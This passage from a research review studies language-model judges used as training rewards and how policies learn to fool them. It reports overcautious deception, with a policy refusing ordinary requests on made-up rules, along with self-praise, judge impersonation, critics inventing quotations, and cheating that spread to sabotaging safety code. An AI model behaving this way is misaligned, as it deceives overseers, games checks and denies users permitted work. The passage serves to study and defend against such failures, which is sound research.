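Later results are encouraging but often have a similar limitation. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones. Training with these rubrics raised the reward by up to 160% for Qwen3-4B and 60% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier methods. Because training directly optimizes the reward, a large increase is weak evidence of better answers. Both models also improved on two separate benchmarks, including the harder version of HealthBench, which is stronger evidence.

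*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small test with expert-written rubrics. The judge cost only about $12. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and perfect scores rose from 21 to 30. Answers also became a third shorter, so the judge wasn't just rewarding length. However, the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, so the gain is probably smaller than it looks.

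Rubrics can also help when questions have an answer key. A correct final answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning, and a rubric can penalise steps that don't make sense. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. These gains don't guarantee that a policy is satisfying the criteria properly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that large gains under a weak judge may disappear under stronger ones.

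### What developers disclose about their own models

The clearest accounts come from Chinese developers of open models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, describes a model that judges its own answers to open-ended questions. The developers report that the model scored 87.0% on RewardBench with one verdict per pair of answers and 89.6% with a majority of six votes, so they used voting when it gave itself feedback.

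Kimi K2's developers used judges in several parts of its training. Judges filtered examples of tool use and checked whether answers followed instructions that a program couldn't verify. An additional check looked for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. Another judge looked for factual claims that weren't supported by the text given to the model.

For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, K2 ranked its own answers by comparing them in pairs. It used three kinds of rubric: the assistant's core values, rules against reward hacking, and criteria that human annotators wrote for particular instructions. K2 first learned to judge by training on preference data. During reinforcement learning, its developers kept training the judge on problems with checkable answers, hoping that its improved judgement would carry over to tasks without such answers.

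*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and, for tasks that are hard to verify, replaces reward models that only output a score with the policy itself. The policy grades answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer. The developers report that this needed only a small set of varied human annotations, and they describe the scoring as "highly robust".

DeepSeek-V4's final stage doesn't use these rewards directly. The developers first trained specialist models with GRPO, then combined them in one student through multi-teacher distillation. A judge's preferences can probably reach the student this way. For instance, if a judge overrated long answers, a specialist would learn to write them and the student would learn to imitate the specialist. The report describes both stages, but not how much of any such bias passes from the specialists to the student.

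The benefit of judging itself is also partly inferred. The K2 report credits its self-judging system with broad improvements, including in creative writing and complex reasoning. But the same training included verifiable rewards, selected examples and limits on answer length, so we can't tell from the final model's scores how much the judge contributed. A controlled comparison like the one by Gunjal and colleagues is better evidence of this, although theirs used a much smaller model.

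Large American companies have also published research that uses judges. Anthropic used one for Constitutional AI, and Liu and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2024 research on deliberative alignment, which used reasoning models as judges in safety training. These papers show that the companies developed the methods, but not which judges, rubrics or reward weights they used for the models they sell in 2026, so we can only guess whether the published methods describe those models.

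## What happens when a model is trained hard against a judge?

A judge can do well on a test set and still be a poor target for training, because training changes which answers it has to grade. Suppose a policy's honest attempts at a set of questions are right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Honest attempts then earn an average reward of

0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56

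and the judge gives the correct verdict on 92% of them. Now suppose the policy sometimes writes in a persuasive style that is always wrong, but that the judge accepts 70% of the time. Those answers earn 0.70, so training makes them more common. If they take over completely, the average reward rises from 0.56 to 0.70 while accuracy falls from 60% to zero. Someone who watched only the reward would think the training was going well.

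Accuracy on the test set barely reveals the problem. If 1% of the test answers were in the persuasive style, the judge's measured accuracy would be 91.4% instead of 92%. Making the judge accept more right answers doesn't help much, because honest attempts would earn only 0.62 even if it accepted all of them. To remove the incentive to use the persuasive style, the judge has to get better at rejecting answers written in it.

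The incentive also depends on how hard the questions are. On questions the policy gets right 20% of the time, honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.22, so any style of wrong answer that the judge accepts more often than that earns more. On questions it gets right 95% of the time, honest attempts earn 0.86, and the persuasive style earns less. So reward hacking should be worst on the questions the policy most often gets wrong.

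### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how true quality changes as a policy trains against an imperfect reward model. It connects overoptimization to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained the policy against a small model while tracking the large model's score, called the gold score. The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

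In reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, so it measures how far training has moved the policy. The constant α reflects how much the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors overtake that gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and returns to its starting level when d is about 7.4. Larger reward models had a smaller β. If β were 0.4 and α were still 1, the gold score would peak at 1.79 when d is about 4.5.

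Best-of-n sampling, a simpler way to use a reward model, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It produced a similar curve, R(d) = d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data.

The fall in true quality probably comes from errors that depend on what is in the answer, such as the judge's tendency to overrate the persuasive style, rather than from random noise in the scores. If a reward model's score were true quality plus well-behaved random noise, selecting for high scores would raise true quality more slowly than the scores suggest, but would never lower it. For example, if quality and noise had equal variance, half of each gain in score would be a gain in true quality.

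More preference data gave better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy didn't overoptimise sooner. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any distance, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

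Later work found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods. Correcting for answer length did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also examined the effect of the amount of preference data, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and trained ones of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

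All three studies used a model's verdicts as the measure of true quality. This works only if the policy's outputs don't get undeservedly high scores from that model as well as from the judge used in training.

### When the gold judge is fooled as well

Liu and colleagues' experiment shows what happens when a policy fools its judge. They trained three small policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps against Qwen3 judges that imitated the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. The gold judge then graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

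Most of the policies trained against judges that gave only a score, without reasoning, eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from those judges. The gold judge's scores for these policies followed the familiar curve, rising and then collapsing. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but every policy showed severe reward hacking by the end, including those trained against a 14-billion-parameter judge. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which didn't prevent the reward hacking.

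With the main reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising until the end of training. The improvement was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then became much faster. This difference had little to do with how well each judge agreed with the gold judge beforehand:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, score only | 87.82 | Fall |
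| 14B, score only, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.72 | Fall |
| 8B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning alone | 85.99 | Fall |
| 4B, reasoning, taught with the gold judge's reasoning | 85.94 | Rise |
| 8B, reasoning, taught with the gold judge's reasoning | 89.34 | Rise |

The third and fourth judges had almost the same agreement but opposite results. The second had the highest agreement, but its policy still failed. A developer choosing a judge could not have used agreement to predict which policy the gold judge would prefer.

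Liu and colleagues read the answers of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it had learned to get high scores by deceiving the gold judge. In the 100 examples they inspected, the policy consistently refused ordinary requests, justified the refusal with rules it had made up, and added text praising its own response. When a user asked for a short essay on good habits, the policy refused, and the gold judge gave the refusal full marks.

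Liu and colleagues had seen signs of manipulation in early tests, so they had already added warnings against it to the judge's instructions. They then rewrote the instructions several more times to target this exact pattern, but the gold judge still missed it.

The deception also worked on a public benchmark. Arena-Hard-V2 uses different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each answer with one from a baseline model instead of scoring it alone. The same policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6% on the creative writing part. Three far more capable models had similar scores: OpenAI's o3 got 92.4%, DeepSeek-R1 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 85.2%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, which are less about writing, the policy scored only 39.1%.

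A second policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. GPT-4.1 itself scored 60.6% on hard prompts as a contestant. The policy invented extra requirements that its own answer met and the other answer didn't. When judging, GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and mark the other answer down.

One likely explanation is that the reasoning judges learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its way of reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool one of them could also fool the gold judge. The results for the third judge in the table support this. That judge wasn't trained on the gold judge's reasoning, and the policies trained against it fooled only that judge. The length of the reasoning mattered too, since policies showed severe reward hacking when trained against a judge that had learned from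 very short samples of the gold judge's reasoning.

Training against either reasoning or non-reasoning judges led to reward hacking, but the gold judge detected it only with the weaker, non-reasoning judges, so these results don't show that reasoning judges are worse. They also don't show that the same strategy would fool every judge. The gold judge and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses, and policies trained from the two Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard than the one trained from Llama.

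*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested 12 pairings of judge and policy and found some evidence that judges that start out better at telling right answers from wrong ones end up less deeply fooled (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). It found no reliable link between a judge's initial skill and how soon the hacking began. With only 12 pairings, the study couldn't separate the effect of the judge's own skill from that of its lead over the policy.

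### Is the judge at fault, or the rubric?

A rubric reward can fail in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet every criterion and still be bad because the rubric left something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured these failures separately.

The Scale AI researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge, and others used gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. A reference panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

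The exploitation rate measures the training judge's mistakes on criteria it has started to credit since the last checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. It is the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
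| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the whole panel rejected most of the criteria that the judge had newly credited. These figures are probably too low, because a criterion counts as wrongly credited only if all three panel members reject it. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical prompts. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

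The judge wrongly credited about 53,000 criteria. In 36% of these cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic, as when a reply to the tenant mentions "wear and tear" without explaining the rule. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

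The panel's comparisons of answers from the trained policy and the original model showed that the rubric itself had failed. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness, and its overall quality fell by about a point.

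The content of the rubrics suggests why. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving things out. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met of the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. A rubric writer can list what a letter to a landlord should mention, but not every false or irrelevant thing it might say.

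On HealthBench too, about three quarters of the rubrics' weight rewards answers for content they include. Earlier gains on HealthBench, such as the one Gunjal and colleagues reported for rubric rewards, may therefore come partly from answers that include more.

The panel's verdicts without rubrics could be wrong. But the best-known bias of model judges, towards longer answers, would have favoured the trained policy, so it can't explain the result. A more serious weakness is that the researchers ran each configuration only once. They also did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would have prevented the decline, so the link between the decline and the rubrics' content is a correlation.

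*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that reward hacking appears late in rubric-based training. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the deceptive policy improved only slowly for hundreds of steps. A short trial run could therefore make a judge look safe.

### Planting a flaw on purpose

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to say what caused a policy to go wrong or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which they know the flaw because they put it there. The reward is

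reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

The clean score comes from an ordinary judge with a rubric. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 if it doesn't. The four features were certain words, phrases that wish the reader well, a particular format, and praise for the answer itself. Each of the eight runs trained Qwen3-4B as the policy on one of two datasets and rewarded only one feature.

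Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The total reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell, and answers with the planted feature took over. How soon this happened varied a lot:

| Feature rewarded | Dataset | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good wishes | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
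| Particular format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both, and a value of 0.5 means the odds of finding it in a good answer were half as high as in a bad one. Features that good answers already contained were exploited sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers, which makes it common enough for the policy to benefit from the bonus. This pattern is plausible, but six runs are too few to establish it.

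The hacking then grew faster when the policy could produce the feature more easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B included the right words every time but produced the required format only 66% of the time. In most runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. In the format run, the share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference.

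*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) also supports the idea that a policy has to come across a weakness before it can exploit it. In a control run against a judge known to be exploitable, only 5 of the policy's 76,800 answers were of the kind that could exploit the judge, and hacking never became widespread. A judge that worked for one policy can still have a serious flaw that the next policy finds early, so a developer can't assume it is safe to reuse.

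The damage in CHERRL also showed up on outside measures. Training without a planted flaw raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a reward for self-praise instead lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. The other two flaws that led to hacking on that dataset wiped out more than half of the gain from clean training. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, the score was 33.3 after clean training and 23.7 after training with the self-praise reward.

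Arena-Hard did not detect this second decline. The policy that had learned self-praise scored 10.5, against 10.3 for the original model and 8.5 for the cleanly trained one. Wang and colleagues think Arena-Hard's judge may simply favor the habits that policy had learned.

CHERRL shows cause and effect more clearly than the other studies, because the planted bonus is the only difference between runs. But the bonus is large, since Wang and colleagues counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5. Real biases may be weaker, and several may act together. The experiments also used only one small policy model.

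### A model that judges itself

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* tested self-rewarding training, in which the policy is its own judge, on the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K. It checked the policy's answers against an answer key that the judge never saw.

Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each problem and then judged them without a reference answer. DPO trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to the ones it had rejected. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers on 1,319 test problems, up from 72% before training. Its accuracy went from 21% to 20%, so the model had learned to write wrong answers that it would accept.

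The wrong answers that the model accepted from itself were shorter than before and neatly laid out, so padding doesn't explain why it accepted them. A control experiment used the same data and algorithm but chose the preferred answers with the answer key. The acceptance rate barely changed, while accuracy rose by 3 points. The earlier rise in the acceptance rate therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

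If a is the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, the judge overstates accuracy by

gap = (1 − a)f − am

In the worked case at the start of this section, the gap between the judge's score and the model's accuracy is 0.4 × 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.10 = −0.04 for honest attempts, so the judge slightly understates accuracy. Once the model has fully adopted the persuasive style, its accuracy a is 0 and the gap is 0.70. The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, because only wrong answers can inflate the score.

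This limit explains why the result was so extreme. The experiment deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer in a fixed format with almost no reasoning. Its accuracy was 21%, so the gap could be at most 79 points, and it was 73.5. When the model could reason normally, it got 84% of a related set of problems right, and the gap was only 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the model was right 89% of the time, and the judge didn't overstate its accuracy.

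The new mistakes fooled other models too. None of these judges had taken part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-training | After the first round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |

A panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accepted it still passed 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. When the policy trained against a panel of this kind, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. The policy had apparently learned to write wrong answers that look right to language models in general.

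Selection without any training had a similar effect. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then picked the one it judged best. The gap between the model's acceptance rate and the picked programs' true success rate grew from 20 percentage points with one program per problem to 59 points with 16. The true success rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

When Gemma-3-12B was trained on its own verdicts, hacking occurred in three of five runs, where the acceptance rate rose but accuracy did not. The other two runs showed no hacking, although all five differed only in their random seed. A single run is therefore not enough to show that a training set-up is safe or that it will always fail.

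*RLSR* (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion about the same idea. In its experiments on arithmetic puzzles and integration problems, a model's own verdicts worked nearly as well as a formal check of the answer. The choice of task may explain the difference. In the arithmetic puzzles, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so checking a solution takes one short calculation. An integral can be checked by differentiating it, which is usually much easier than finding it. To check a bare final answer to a word problem, the judge has to solve the problem again. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the GSM8K problems when it worked through them by itself, so it was able to catch most of these mistakes, but it didn't use that ability when grading finished answers.

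### What each standard of quality can detect

The studies disagree about how bad reward hacking gets partly because each used a different standard of true quality.

| Study | Standard of quality | What it can establish | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | One stronger judge | Whether a judge that agrees with the standard also trains a good policy | Answers that fool the stronger judge |
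| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Three strong judges, with and without rubrics | Whether the judge or the rubric failed | Errors that all three judges share |
| Wang and colleagues | The same judge without the planted bonus | What caused the hacking and when it began | How strong a real judge's biases are |
| *More Convincing, Not More Correct* | An answer key | How many accepted answers are wrong | Quality on tasks with no single answer |

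The answer key is the most trustworthy of these standards, but it covers only questions that hardly need a judge. On open-ended tasks, all the main results depend on a model's judgments. Liu and colleagues would have reported a success if they had not read the answers themselves. None of the four studies used human ratings of the trained policies as its main standard. Human ratings of even a few hundred answers per policy would be the most useful addition.

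### Does learned cheating spread?

A policy that cheats on its training tasks may only be a worse policy, or it may also learn to misbehave in other situations, a more serious problem that researchers call emergent misalignment.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning by making the automatic tests pass without solving the problem. The model then behaved worse in unrelated situations, and in some cases tried to sabotage code for safety research.

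*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicated the effect in a simple open-source training environment, averaging four or five training runs for each condition. Reward hacking raised the rate of misbehaviour on separate tests. Training in an environment hardened against hacking lowered that rate, which suggests that the cheating caused the increase, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

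Inoculation prompting also reduced the spread. During training, the prompt says that exploiting the reward is acceptable, so doing it no longer counts as disobedience. The model may still cheat on the task, but it is less likely to misbehave elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* tried to get the same protection by fine-tuning the model on made-up documents, a common way to give a model a new belief. The model's behaviour suggested it had adopted the belief, but reward hacking still made it more misaligned.

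It is an open question whether fooling a judge leads a model to misbehave in other settings, as cheating a verifiable reward did for MacDiarmid and colleagues' model. The studies of judges described above measured only the quality of answers. The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the spread may depend on whether the model has learned to do something it was told not to do. A policy that drifts towards longer answers or kind wishes breaks no obvious rule. Liu and colleagues' policy, which invented rules to excuse its refusals and then vouched for its own answers, is closer to the cheating that spread. Running MacDiarmid and colleagues' misbehaviour tests on that policy would be a direct check.

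## What keeps a judge reliable during training?

Kenton and colleagues suspect that hard enough training will expose the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. In every set-up they tried, a policy trained directly on a judge's verdicts learned to fool the judge. Developers can respond by giving the judge more evidence, adding or replacing judges, or limiting how much the policy changes. They can also check the results using a method that isn't part of the reward.

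### A critic that argues against each solution

In debate training, a critic argues against the policy's answer before the judge decides. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018. They hoped a weak judge could follow two strong models' argument about an answer it couldn't assess by itself.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition mathematics. One policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both solver and critic under different prompts. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic read the problem and solution and wrote a short critique. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then read everything and gave eight verdicts on whether the solver's final answer was correct. As before, the solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts, and the critic got the remainder. Training never changed the judge or used the true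 answers.

For each problem, the software picked one turn to train. It generated the earlier turns once, sampled several versions of the chosen turn and continued each version until there was a verdict. About half of each batch therefore trained the solver and half the critic. After training, users would get only the solver's first answer, so the critic is there only to make the reward more accurate.

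The judge was weaker than the policy for most of the training. It solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Replacing the true answers with a judge lowered the score by 4.7 points, and the critic recovered 2.1 of them, or about 45%. The percentage is uncertain because the score with true answers comes from a single run. If that score were really 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the critic would have recovered about two thirds of the loss. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they note that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

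With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then declined as training continued, while with the critic it stayed close to its best level. This is the more useful result because, on a task with no answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance:

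MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. In the earlier example, the policy's honest attempts are right 60% of the time, and it can also write in a persuasive style that is always wrong. The judge's coefficient is 0.84 on honest attempts. If half of the answers are in the persuasive style, the coefficient drops to 0.37, even though the average reward rises from 0.56 to 0.63.

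In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily with the judge alone and held up for much longer with the critic. This was because, without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's reviews also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

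When training with debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and the solver needed more steps to reach its peak.

### Why the critiques had to be short

In early experiments without a length limit, the critic's responses grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards long text. If the critic always wins, a right solution earns no more reward than a wrong one, so the solver has nothing to learn from. Accuracy collapsed in those runs.

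The game also favors the critic because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for any objection the critic might raise.

Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, using the prompt and a penalty that grew with each extra word. All three limits kept training stable and gave similar peak accuracy. They tested nothing between 150 words and no limit, so the length at which training becomes unstable is unknown. At 150 words, the critic was already more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated the game. A short limit may also leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

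Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues a case whether or not the client is guilty. In their view, the method is working correctly even when the critic lies, as long as the solver's first answer ends up right. But they admit that the critic fell short of this ideal. Although it pointed out real mistakes and missing steps, it also wrote in capitals and insisted that a solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. The standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training, but it rarely did by the end because confirming them earned no reward.

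A similar experiment by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau, also from 2026, shows a stronger form of this problem. Their solver and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The solver's accuracy on competition mathematics rose more with a critic than with the judge alone, but less than with true answers. However, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in strong, emotive language. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge slowed this but didn't prevent it. The published curves come from one random seed.

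The solver could improve while the judge got worse because training favours right solutions as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic's attacks leave the judge accepting only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A right solution still earns 0.15 more reward on average, down from 0.85 when the judge accepted 90% and 5%. The critic's attacks therefore weaken the training signal, but the signal can reverse if the solver fools the judge, as in the earlier example of the persuasive style.

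Kenton and colleagues think that Wells and colleagues restricted their policy's reasoning to 768 tokens because the policy had nearly mastered its problems before training. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and they limited the critic's length. Because the two experiments differ in so many ways, they don't show which difference kept the judge from deteriorating.

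The judge is part of the difficulty. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the true answers. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or too hard to change.

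### When a weak judge benefits from a critic

A critic should matter more when the judge can't solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues tested this by switching off the judge's hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to under 50 words. The policy then fooled the judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped more. With both, the weakened judge produced a policy almost as accurate as the one the normal judge produced with only a critic. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, which stayed reliable without it.

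The debates were less encouraging. With the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver responded with accusations and wrote in capital letters.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied debates without any training and identified two conditions for a critic to help. The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when given only the solver's side. The judge also has to check the critic's objection rather than summarise it as testimony. A judge that merely repeats objections will reject good answers whenever the critic is confident, as Wells and colleagues' judge did.

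*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a related post by the same researchers, reports that debate helped only when the judge was above a certain ability level. Three pairs of models above that level improved, including Claude Opus 4.6 as debater with Opus 4.5 as judge. The paper notes that its pairings can't fully separate the critic's advantage over the judge from broader differences in ability.

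Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found that critics that didn't train alongside the solver gave results no better than the judge alone, and concluded that training both together is essential. They also describe 2026 work by Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by sampling up to 20 answers and keeping the most successful. In that test, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. The test covered ten programming questions and didn't update any weights, so it is weaker evidence about a long training run.

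*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used questions about short stories. The judge could see the stories only through the debaters' quotations, and each debater had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Training the debaters to win made the judge's verdicts more accurate. But a judge that lacks the full text has a different problem from one that has all the material and can't follow the mathematics.

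Two simpler ideas failed in the DeepMind experiments. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy then declined faster.

Debate also depends on the solver and critic competing. If both were already misaligned, they could cooperate to fool the judge. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and accuracy still reached about its usual peak. They call this a mild test because a prompt is much easier to override than a learned tendency.

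### Panels of judges and ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to ask several judges and combine their scores. Suppose three judges score one letter to the landlord 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and another letter 1, 1 and 0.2. The rule for combining the scores decides which letter training favours:

| Rule | First letter | Second letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.20 |
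| Mean minus half the variance | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Taking the minimum is safer if the judge that gave 0.2 detected an invented law that the other two missed. If that judge is merely biased against short letters, the minimum lets its bias set the reward, and the policy in effect trains against the harshest judge alone. Subtracting part of the variance is a compromise that penalises disagreement without letting any single judge determine the reward.

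None of these rules helps when all the judges make the same mistake. If all three give 0.9 to a letter that cites an invented law, that letter beats the first one under every rule, and there is no disagreement to penalise.

The same problem affects accept-or-reject verdicts. In the earlier example, one judge accepts 90% of right answers, 5% of ordinary wrong answers and 70% of wrong answers in the persuasive style. The table shows the average reward when three such judges vote.

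| Panel | Honest attempts | Persuasive style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Majority of three, independent verdicts | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| All three must accept, independent verdicts | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Either rule, with judges that always agree | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The majority vote increases the reward for the persuasive style, because voting amplifies whatever most judges already tend to do. Requiring all three judges to accept removes the incentive to use that style, but only if their verdicts are independent. Even with independent verdicts, the incentive returns on hard questions. If honest attempts are right only 20% of the time, they receive a reward of about 0.15 under this rule, while the persuasive style receives 0.34.

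The best-known panel of judges is PoLL, which Verga and colleagues at Cohere introduced in 2024. They combined three smaller models from different families and found that the panel matched human judgements better than one large judge did, at less than a seventh of the cost. They did not train a policy on the panel's verdicts.

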